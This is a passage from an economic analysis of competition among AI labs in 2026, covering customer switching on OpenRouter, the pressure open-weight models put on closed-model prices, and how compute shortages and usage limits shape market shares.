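OpenRouter's customers are probably the most ready to switch. They chose a service that makes switching easy, they pay as they go, and many build applications in which a better or cheaper model quickly affects results. The data exclude large companies' negotiated contracts and the labs' own products, including subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as rates for revenue that rivals can realistically compete for.

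These customers switch quickly, even though many use only one model at a time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 36% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month studied. The other 64% may still have switched models since the previous month. The paper also found that only 6% to 13% of new accounts at the five leading labs were still using the same lab's models in their twelfth week.

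Zhang and colleagues examined model use within 277 applications and found that older versions declined because applications replaced them, rather than because applications using old models lost business to others. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, and even sooner in coding applications. Some of those applications are coding assistants that offer customers a choice of models, so the company behind the assistant can test and integrate models for thousands of programmers at once.

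Data from the hosting company Vercel also show fast turnover. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life in these data is six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. As with OpenRouter, some of this movement is between versions from the same lab.

Individual subscribers change labs often too. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that the major AI services kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. Switching rose around major model releases. The share of customers paying for several services (multi-homing) fell as the services' capabilities became more alike. Multi-homing can therefore decline while competition stays strong, because customers with less need for a second service can still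 switch to another.

Large companies usually replace models more slowly than applications on OpenRouter do, because of contracts and security reviews, but it is hard to judge how much more slowly. If they took four times as long, a half-life of 12 weeks would become nearly a year. The factor of four is only an illustration, but a delay that long would give a lab that had fallen behind time to release a better model before it lost most of its business customers.

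### A contested lead, a duopoly or early tipping

Anthropic's rise could reflect early tipping or a run of better models. Its share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined API sales rose from 60% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. Its lead over an even split thus grew from 10 points to 14, as it would in the two-firm model if the multiplier were above 1. Two years of data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and shortages of computing capacity may also have distorted the shares.

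OpenAI's earlier fall and Codex's recent rise are both evidence against tipping. OpenAI lost half its share even though it started with a larger lead over its rivals than it has had since. The share of programmers using Codex rose from 3% to 16% in about six months, while Claude Code was also growing fast. If the market were self-reinforcing, Codex would have struggled to grow that quickly from such a small base, even with OpenAI's money.

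The evidence for a lasting duopoly is mainly about spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86% of API spending in Menlo's latest survey, up from 67% a year earlier. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also shows the two gaining share, but it compares only start-ups and so leaves out Google. One year is too short to call the pattern lasting, though. Google led on OpenRouter for a day and has a 24% share of companies' main agent platforms, which suggests that it could still return as a close third.

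The market has become more concentrated, but the data suggest that the lead is still contested. Anthropic has led most measures of coding and API spending, though it has had to keep releasing models to stay ahead. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dollar growth stalled in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending by the heaviest AI users among more than 85,000 US businesses peaked in July.

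A market leader that faces competition can still have some power over its customers. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has been strict about discounts once companies use up the tokens they have bought. A firm with little bargaining power would struggle to do that. But OpenAI has responded by being more flexible, so customers who object to Anthropic's terms have an alternative.

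The best test of how secure Anthropic's lead is would come if a rival stayed clearly ahead of it in capability for six months or more. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lab a quarter of a standard deviation behind an equally priced rival would sell about half as much as that rival on OpenRouter. If Anthropic's share of large companies' spending hardly changed over the same period, switching costs would be protecting its lead, and fast turnover on OpenRouter would be weak evidence that the lead was insecure.

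## How far open-weight models limit the leading labs

Customers who dislike every leading lab's terms can turn to an open-weight model. The lab that made it can't cut off anyone who already has a copy of the weights (the trained parameters). Cursor was using such a model months before OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. According to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

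### Many hosts for the same model

Most closed models are sold only by the lab that made them, and a few cloud companies sell the rest under contract. Hosts of open-weight models need no such contract. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each on OpenRouter in late 2025, although 137 others had only one.

Companies that host the same open-weight model sell nearly the same product, so competition should push its price close to the cost of computing. Providers do change prices more often for open-weight models, in 10.5% of weeks when weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

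But the competition is far from perfect. Demirer and colleagues found that some hosts charged several times as much as others for the same model, and that a host with a 1% lower price handled only about 1.1% more tokens. If customers cared only about price, a small discount would have won nearly all of them.

The lab that made the model can also raise its own price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 16 August 2026 DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level. Other hosts with spare hardware can undercut such an increase if the lab has published the model's weights.

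### A large share of tokens, a small share of money

Demirer and colleagues estimate from the list prices of 152 models that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. The estimate ranges from 85% to 91%, depending on which other model features they hold constant. They round the 87% figure to 90% in their summary.

The discount for open-weight models is smaller among the best models. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September 2026 scored three points below the top closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much.

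Demirer and colleagues give conflicting figures for customers' use of these cheaper models in 2025. They write in their introduction that the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens was "consistently below 30%", but their chart of weekly use shows it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December. The introduction must be wrong about the summer, though 30% is close to the average for the year. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, used OpenRouter's internal records and found an average of about 27% over the year to November. They put the share in late 2025 at about a third, so the two studies' figures differ for the end of the year.

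Demirer and colleagues attribute the autumn decline to closed models from xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1. A closed lab can therefore win back price-conscious programmers by selling a cheap model.

In 2026, the open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens rose much further. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which tracks the ten largest labs on OpenRouter, reports that open-weight models rose from 40% in March to 60% in mid-June. By November, they had 71.7%, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a machine-written summary of a post by the model library Hugging Face. Vercel's customers also moved toward open-weight models, which handled 56% of their tokens in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026).

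Larger companies use open-weight models much less. 岳 reports Menlo Ventures' estimate that these models' share of the tokens used by US companies rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of the companies' spending on models fell from 6% to 4%.

| Open-weight models' share of | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 26.8% | 71.7% (November) |
| Tokens through Vercel's gateway | – | 56% (August) |
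| US companies' tokens | 11% | 19% (September) |
| US companies' spending on models | 6% | 4% (September) |

Open-weight models' share of tokens could rise while their share of spending fell because their average price dropped over the year to about a third of its earlier level. It reached $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, a company that buys 19 million open-weight tokens and 81 million closed ones pays $2.47 for the first and $56.70 for the second, so open-weight models account for 19% of its tokens and 4% of its spending.

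OpenRouter's total also depends heavily on one cheap model. Its *LLM Rankings* put a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 77.8 trillion tokens in a week in early December, about six times as many as any other lab's most-used model.

None of these figures covers coding alone, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the open-weight share of coding in 2026. Claude Code and Codex receive about 70% of what companies pay for coding tools, so even if every other tool ran only on open-weight models, those models would account for at most 30% of the spending, and much of that would go to the companies that make the tools. The open-weight share of coding tokens could be far higher. Companies that run open-weight models on their own machines also spend money that doesn't appear in these figures.

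### The value of the last bit of ability

For coding, a cheap model can cost more than an expensive one once we count the programmer's time. Suppose a leading lab's model costs $3 per task and an open-weight model costs 90% less, or $0.30. Suppose also that each failed attempt takes 40 minutes of a programmer's time, which costs $50 at $75 an hour. The open-weight model saves $2.70 per task, but it costs more overall if it fails on more than about five extra tasks per hundred. If a failure cost only $1 to fix, as it might in a simple translation, the open-weight model would be cheaper however often it failed.

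This fits Demirer and colleagues' data from OpenRouter, where the models used for programming had an average benchmark score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for those used for translation.

Leading models may have an advantage only on a narrow range of tasks. Mozilla compared open and closed models by the length of task they can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It concluded that both kinds could handle tasks of under eight hours, only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, and neither could handle longer ones. A company can send the eight-to-twelve-hour tasks to a leading lab and shorter ones to a cheaper host.

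Open-weight models often score close to the leading labs' models on coding benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of real software repairs, Kimi K3 scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Fable 5. Mozilla notes that the labs ran most of these tests themselves.

### Which customers leave

Economists have modelled how a lab should set prices when its customers' work differs this much in value. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, begin with a single lab that can't see what its customers do with their tokens. Each customer has s tasks, each worth w. They show that the lab can replace these two numbers with one,

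θ = w × s^(1 − α − β),

where α and β measure how much extra input and output tokens improve a result. If both are 0.25, then θ = w × √s. A student with four times as many tasks as a lawyer, each worth half as much, has the same θ as the lawyer. The lab doesn't need to tell them apart, because the same plan suits both.

A later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), adds competition from open-weight models. Smolin describes the result in *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics. Customers with low-value work leave for the open-weight model, while those with high-value work stay with the leading lab. Customers in between might leave or split their work between the two, so the lab does best to charge them less.

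As a simplified example, suppose an open-weight model costs $10 a month and its work is worth 80% as much as that of the leading lab's model, which costs the lab $30 a month per customer to run. The lab can then charge at most $10 plus the difference in value between the two models' work.

For a customer whose work with the leading model is worth $50 a month, that limit is $20, which is less than the lab's cost, so the customer leaves. A customer whose work is worth $200 would pay up to $50, and one whose work is worth $1,000 would pay up to $210. Without the open-weight model, the lab could have charged each of them almost the full value of the work. In this example the lab knows what each customer's work is worth, whereas in the economists' model it has to design plans that lead customers to sort themselves.

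This sorting would produce the pattern in Menlo's figures, where open-weight models gain tokens but lose share of spending. It also gives many customers a reason to use both kinds of model. In a survey that Mozilla commissioned, half the programmers who worked with AI models used both open and closed ones, 29% used only open ones, and 21% used only closed ones.

### When the same model isn't the same service

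Two hosts can run the same weights and give a coding assistant different results. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) compared hosts of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, using records from AI Ping, a service that monitors hosts and directs requests to them. Hosts' list prices for a model were usually close to those of the lab that made it. Hosts differed much more in speed, error messages, support for standard request formats and maximum request length. Demirer and colleagues found larger price differences on OpenRouter, possibly because it lists different hosts from AI Ping.

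These differences can stop an agent partway through a job. An agent's requests grow longer as the job goes on, so a host with a low length limit may accept the first forty-nine requests and reject the fiftieth. Some hosts returned the wrong error code or an empty error message, so a harness couldn't determine whether to retry. Hosts may also compress the weights to save money, which can change the model's answers.

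Buyers can therefore gain by choosing a host carefully. Li and colleagues estimate that, compared with buying from the lab that made each model, routing requests among suitable hosts would have cut the cost of one model by 38% and nearly doubled the average speed of another. They work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits from such findings, and they didn't test whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

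Many companies don't want this extra work. In Mozilla's survey, open-weight models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Asked about obstacles, 27% of respondents named the cost of infrastructure, 26% security, privacy or legal compliance, and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. People who had given up on open-weight models were more likely to mention operating problems than those who had kept using them, but worries about cost and compliance were about equally common in both groups. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it may be inclined to blame poor tools rather than the models themselves.

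Security rules can still decide which model a customer uses. Closed labs usually offer the certifications and privacy terms that a hospital or bank requires, while a customer using an open-weight model may have to arrange them with each host. A model's origin also matters. An American company can run a Chinese model on American machines without sending any code to China, which satisfies a rule about where data goes but not a rule against Chinese models.

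### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

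This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it. If its successor took four months to arrive and was also 64 days behind, the lag would grow to about 184 days before dropping back to 64, and would average about four months.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also puts the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated three months. Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Labs can prepare their models for a test whose questions they have seen, so the private results may be closer to what customers experience. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates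 a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

There is little sign that the lag is disappearing. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended the trend on one popular index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days for that date supports Dborin's doubts, though it comes from a different index.

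Mozilla's data on task length are more favourable to open-weight models. The length of task that open-weight models can finish doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would close a 4.4-month lag in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a reason not to rely on that projection.

Open-weight models can win much more work even if they stay just as far behind the leading models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue. A model four months behind was of little use to programmers when even the leading models could barely do the work, but now that the leading models do it well, one four months behind is often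 good enough.

### What could weaken this competition

Most of the pressure that open-weight models put on American labs comes from a few Chinese labs. Menlo estimates that 89% of US companies' spending on open-weight models goes to Chinese models, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi. Another 7% goes to Meta's Llama.

If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, hosts could still offer its existing models, but those models would fall further behind. If no one else released a new model either, today's three-month lag would grow to 15 months by next December. Other companies could train the published models further, as Cursor did, but few are equipped to do so. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that only 10% of AI programmers further train models, and 91% of those rely on outside partners. Outsiders also could not easily repeat the original training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight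 releases and found that none included a full account of the training data.

Labs may also lack the money to keep releasing open-weight models. When a customer pays an independent host to run one of these models, the lab that trained it may earn nothing.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Hosts in other countries could therefore keep running the Chinese models they have. The controls could still delay future releases, and a two-month wait for a licence would add two months to the lag. The draft leaves Chinese labs free to sell access over the internet, but their customers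 would again depend on a supplier that could cut them off.

The United States could also restrict Chinese models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In July, 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, signed a letter warning against too many restrictions on open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*. By Raschka's measure, a ban in December would have put the best open-weight model available to American customers about six months behind the frontier instead of three. The gap would have been even wider before Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December.

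### A limit on prices and a limit on the lead

Open-weight models could restrain a leading lab by limiting what it can charge or how far ahead it can get. If they are consistently a few months behind, they limit the lab's prices much more than its lead.

When a leading lab's model gains a new ability, the lab can charge extra for it until an open-weight model can do the same and many hosts offer it at close to cost. Suppose the ability brings in an extra $100 million a month. The lab earns an extra $400 million if open-weight models take four months to match it, and $1.2 billion if they take a year. Faster matching therefore reduces what the lab can earn from each advance, even if the lab always has a newer one to sell.

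So far, this pressure has rarely made labs cut the price of an existing model. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually stayed at their launch price, and that their successors were more capable at about the same price. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 83% between January and November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), but much of that drop could have come from customers moving to cheaper models.

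The same steady lag keeps the leader in front. With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, a leading model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the leader can finish a 12-hour task, the open-weight model can finish one of about 7 hours. Eleven months later, the leader would be at 48 hours and the open-weight model at about 28. The difference would have grown from 5 hours to 20, though the ratio would be the same. If progress sped up and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would grow too.

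An open-weight model can hold down prices if it is good enough for most customers' work, but it has to match the leader at the hardest tasks to erase a lead in capability. Comparisons between open-weight and leading models cover only models that labs have released, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Open-weight models still offer some protection against one lab gaining a decisive advantage. Any rival with enough hardware can start from a model a few months behind the leading lab's released models, even if its own research has gone badly. A lab that wanted to use a new capability against everyone else would have to do so before an open-weight model caught up, which currently takes about half a year in cybersecurity.

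## How compute shortages decide which provider users pick

A rival lab or an independent host can take over a customer's work only if it has enough chips to run the model. A lab that is short of chips has to turn some work away, and that work may go to the customer's second choice. Market shares then depend on which lab has spare chips as well as which model people prefer.

A lab can run short of computing capacity, or compute, even after signing contracts for plenty of it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst points out that contracted capacity may not yet have power, permits or working machines. If a data centre is late, the lab has to limit usage, delay new customers or look elsewhere for compute that is scarcer and may be more expensive.

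### How a lab turns work away

Subscribers usually experience a shortage as a usage limit. Claude Code and Codex have both had five-hour and weekly limits. *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* (Woolf, 2026) explains that five-hour limits spread out use so that the servers aren't overloaded, while weekly limits stop subscribers from using a month's allowance in a day and then cancelling. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, a subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for it to reset, upgrade to a bigger plan or buy credits. Someone who also subscribes to another lab's assistant can switch to it at no extra cost.

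Users can reach a limit even when a lab has plenty of chips, because a flat-price plan without limits would let a few people run agents all night for $20 a month. Limits that tighten at busy times are better evidence of a shortage. So are limits on API customers, who pay for every token, because a lab with spare chips has little reason to refuse requests at full price. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic both tightened limits at busy times and limited API customers.

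Slow answers and failed requests can move work to another provider without anyone deciding to switch. If Anthropic's own platform is slow, an aggregator such as OpenRouter can send the request to a cloud provider that also sells Claude, so Anthropic keeps the business. The request goes to another lab's model only if the customer has named that model as a fallback.

A lab short of compute can also keep its users by offering them a smaller model. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within about three hours of one another. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Sonnet model kept working while the larger Opus returned errors. Claude users who could manage with Sonnet didn't need to switch to another lab.

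Higher prices would also reduce demand. If use fell by about 1.1% for every 1% rise in price, in line with Demirer and colleagues' estimate for hosts on OpenRouter, a lab with 70 units of demand but chips to serve only 50 would have to raise its price by about 36% to remove the excess. It would then earn 36% more from the same chips. Yet labs rarely change the price of an existing model. A lab that expects more chips within months may prefer to limit use temporarily rather than raise prices and risk losing customers for good.

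Labs can also hold back a new model, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Fable 5 because it was unsure how much capacity it would have. Delays can happen for reasons other than capacity, and Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks.

### An even split can hide a preference

Suppose customers want 100 units of work done, and they prefer lab A for 70 units and lab B for 30. A has chips for 50 units and B has chips for 60. The 20 units that A can't serve go to B, so each lab ends up with half the market, although customers prefer A for more than twice as much work as B.

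If A expands its capacity to 80, it can serve everyone who prefers it, and the split becomes 70/30 even though nobody's opinion of either lab has changed. If customers had been indifferent between the two labs, they would have had no reason to switch when A added capacity.

| Situation | A serves | B serves | Not served | A's share of work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has chips for 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
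| A has chips for 50, and only half the work it turns away can go to B | 50 | 40 | 10 | 56% |
| A has chips for 80 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| A has chips for 80, but a quarter of the overflow stays with B | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65% |
| A has an outage | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0% |

*An illustration with 100 units of demand. B has chips for 60 throughout.*

Multi-homing matters most in the second row. If half the work that A turns away belongs to customers with no account at B, 10 units don't get done. A's share is then larger than in the first row, even though A does the same amount of work. When more customers also have an account at B, more of the work A turns away reaches B and adds to B's revenue.

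The fourth row allows for habit. Some customers who try B because A is full will like it, or won't bother to go back. A temporary shortage can therefore have a lasting effect on market shares, though a smaller one than the split during the shortage suggests.

Fradkin suggested in April 2025 that capacity constraints may limit how much of the market one provider can capture. They can also interrupt tipping. In the earlier two-firm model with a multiplier of 1.2 and no multi-homing, a firm that starts with 55% of users passes 60% in the fourth month. If it has only enough chips to serve 60% of users, its growth stops there and the market appears to have settled, but growth resumes when the firm gets more chips, unless customers' habits or the rival's products have changed in the meantime.

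The analyst Nick Patience reports a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. If these differences reflect shortages, Anthropic is in A's position in the example, and its large share of business spending would be even larger if it had more chips.

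The survey is only rough evidence of this, because it counted plan allowances along with rate limits and capacity caps. A company that buys a small plan and uses it up would count as blocked even if Anthropic had idle machines. Claude is also especially popular for coding, and programmers who run agents for hours are more likely to reach a limit than people who ask a chatbot a few questions.

### Why scarce chips protect profits

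The Bertrand paradox, which Narayanan and Kapur apply to AI models, holds only if each firm can serve the whole market. If two labs with plenty of chips sell identical models and one charges $10, the other can charge $9.99 and take every customer, so they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches cost.

A lab with no spare chips gains nothing by undercutting its rival, because it can't serve the customers it would win. In 1983, David Kreps and José Scheinkman modeled firms that first choose their capacity and then compete on price. Under their assumptions, the firms keep a profit margin and share the market, even though their products are identical.

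For example, suppose customers would take 120 units for free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price, and that a unit of capacity costs $30 to build and nothing to run. If each lab builds 120 units, undercutting drives the price to zero and neither recovers its investment. If each builds only 30, they can sell all 60 units at $60 each, and each lab makes a profit of 30 × ($60 − $30) = $900.

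Neither lab can earn more by changing its price. A lower price would bring in customers it couldn't serve. If one lab charged $70 while the other stayed at $60, it would sell 20 units instead of 30, and its revenue would fall from $1,800 to $1,400. Building more capacity wouldn't raise profit either. A lab with 40 units would push the market price down to $50 and make 40 × ($50 − $30) = $800, less than the $900 it makes with 30 units.

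The result assumes that when the cheaper firm sells out, its units go to the customers who value the product most. It also assumes that capacity stays fixed while firms set prices. Labs order most of their compute years ahead, which fits the second assumption, but they can also move chips between research and serving customers, so their capacity isn't completely fixed.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this theory. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue a year later. Anthropic explained in its prospectus that revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to buy. Rising demand for a limited supply would have that effect, but so would a better model that customers were willing to pay more for, and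 the accounts don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Changes in limits and movements of users

Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, after some had been running Claude Code almost continuously. By spring 2026, it was rationing access more widely, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

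The clearest case of new chips leading to looser limits came on 6 May 2026. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and would add over 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, stopped lowering them at peak hours for individual subscribers, and raised its API limits for Opus models. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the deal was meant to raise subscribers' limits.

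The earlier limits seem to have come from a real chip shortage. Anthropic made cuts at peak hours, as we would expect from a lab without enough chips, and ended them as soon as it had arranged for more. However, it may also have favored this explanation because a shortage implies that the product is popular.

A week later, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as a limited-time promotion and gives no reason for it. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) counts four successive end dates for the promotion over four months.

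On 29 August, Anthropic announced that it would permanently set the weekly limits 25% above their old level from 14 September. Taking the limit before May as 100, it rose to 150 during the promotion and then fell to 125, so subscribers lost about 17% of the allowance they had been using. Headlines such as *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* (Saini, 2026) presented the change as an increase, but Anthropic itself acknowledged the reduction in a second post.

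At the same time, OpenAI was giving away more usage. In June, it began letting Codex users save up limit resets, and some could earn up to three more by referring friends (Siddiqui, 2026, *You can now beat ChatGPT Codex rate limits, if you have friends*). In July, it reset everyone's weekly limit six times in two weeks. Woolf calculates that one reset is worth $25 to a subscriber who fully uses a $100 monthly plan. OpenAI had also dropped Codex's five-hour limit, according to posts collected by the tracking site Codex Resets, while the number of people using Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work rose from 7 million to 9 million in a few days.

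OpenAI may have had more spare capacity than Anthropic, or been more willing to use its chips to win customers. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that the team was doing "approximately millions of things" to keep the systems running, so OpenAI probably didn't have much spare capacity.

By August, OpenAI reported about 20 million weekly users for these products. The data company TickerTrends estimated that Codex's revenue grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code. By the same estimates, Claude Code was 2.4 times as large as Codex in early July and about 1.7 times as large five weeks later.

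Only the timing suggests that customers left a lab with tight limits for one with loose limits. Claude Code's weekly limits were 50% above normal throughout those weeks, so they had not become tighter. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in early July, which gave people another reason to try Codex. Huxiu says Claude Code's growth slowed because most of the programmers who were easy to win had already joined.

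The estimate for Codex is also weak. TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assumed 45% came from Codex. The 20.8% therefore measures growth in OpenAI's business revenue, whether or not coding drove it.

In November, OpenAI effectively tightened its limits instead. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reports that the company had been deducting too little from subscribers' allowances for some requests to its newest models. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits sooner at the same price, but OpenAI didn't publish how much sooner. From December, a single allowance covers both ChatGPT and Codex, so heavy use of one leaves less for the other.

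To show that usage limits lead customers to move work to rival assistants, we would need records of what individual customers did after reaching a limit. A lab could test this by raising the limit for a random group of subscribers and comparing their use of rival assistants with that of other subscribers, but no lab seems to have published such a test.

### Whether the shortage will last

Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient algorithms to end the scarcity of tokens, so they don't think labs will be able to use it to raise their margins. They point to the American railways, which earned high returns while demand exceeded capacity and then went bankrupt in large numbers once capacity caught up. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies expanded fibre capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, and prices crashed.

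A temporary shortage can still last for years if demand keeps growing. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) described bitter rivals forming alliances and executives stepping in personally to secure computing power. Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered won't arrive until between 2028 and 2031. However, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back frontier compute in the near term.

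The shortage appeared to be easing by late November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic had returned some chips to SpaceX, and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips by almost 30%. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to sublet servers.

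Other evidence points to a shortage. The Futurum survey, also from November, found widespread limits on Claude. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that rent cloud capacity and resell it were finding it harder to get enough. These companies include hosts of open-weight models, so a customer who turns to an open-weight model because a leading lab has no spare capacity may find that the model's host is short of chips too. One company can have too many chips while another has too few, because they need different chips in different places at different times.

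When capacity catches up with demand, labs will have a strong reason to fill it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its future compute whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little notice. If a lab has paid for 80 units and sells only 60, almost any price for the other 20 is better than leaving the chips idle. If several labs are in that position, competition will look more like Bertrand's model, in which prices fall toward the cost of running the machines.

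A leading lab's market share and its profit margin could therefore move in opposite directions. In the 70/30 example, A gains 20 points of share when it gets more chips, but it may have to lower its prices to keep them in use. The end of a shortage could make the market more concentrated without making the leader more profitable.

Contracts signed during a shortage could help a lab keep customers after it ends. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to move large customers to multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with fixed minimum spending in exchange for cheaper tokens. A customer who accepts such a deal has less reason to send work to another lab once that lab has spare compute.

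### Rival assistants, shared suppliers

Someone who uses both Claude Code and a rival's assistant relies on two labs, but their compute supplies are not independent. Anthropic rents capacity from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which own Antigravity, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, respectively. Microsoft also sells access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Azure, so a company that buys both there still depends on a single cloud.

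By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had listed roughly $895 billion of compute commitments in its amended prospectus, according to Patience. The total includes arrangements Anthropic can cancel and others that may never go ahead. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft regardless of use.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | Competing products |
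|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Gemini, Antigravity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Grok, Cursor |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Ergo |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | GitHub Copilot |

*Figures from Sean and Zinner. The end dates and the SpaceX figure come from the October prospectus, before Anthropic returned some of SpaceX's chips.*

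*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". The suppliers could also learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders. Anthropic leased the chips at Colossus 1 from a rival, SpaceX. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, explained that he was willing to lease them because the company's own AI division had already moved its training to a newer site.

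Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027. That is only about two weeks more than the notice OpenAI gave Cursor. SpaceX would lose about $3.1 billion a month if it ended the full arrangement, so it has a strong reason to continue. But if SpaceX, which owns Cursor, did cancel, Claude Code users could face tighter limits.

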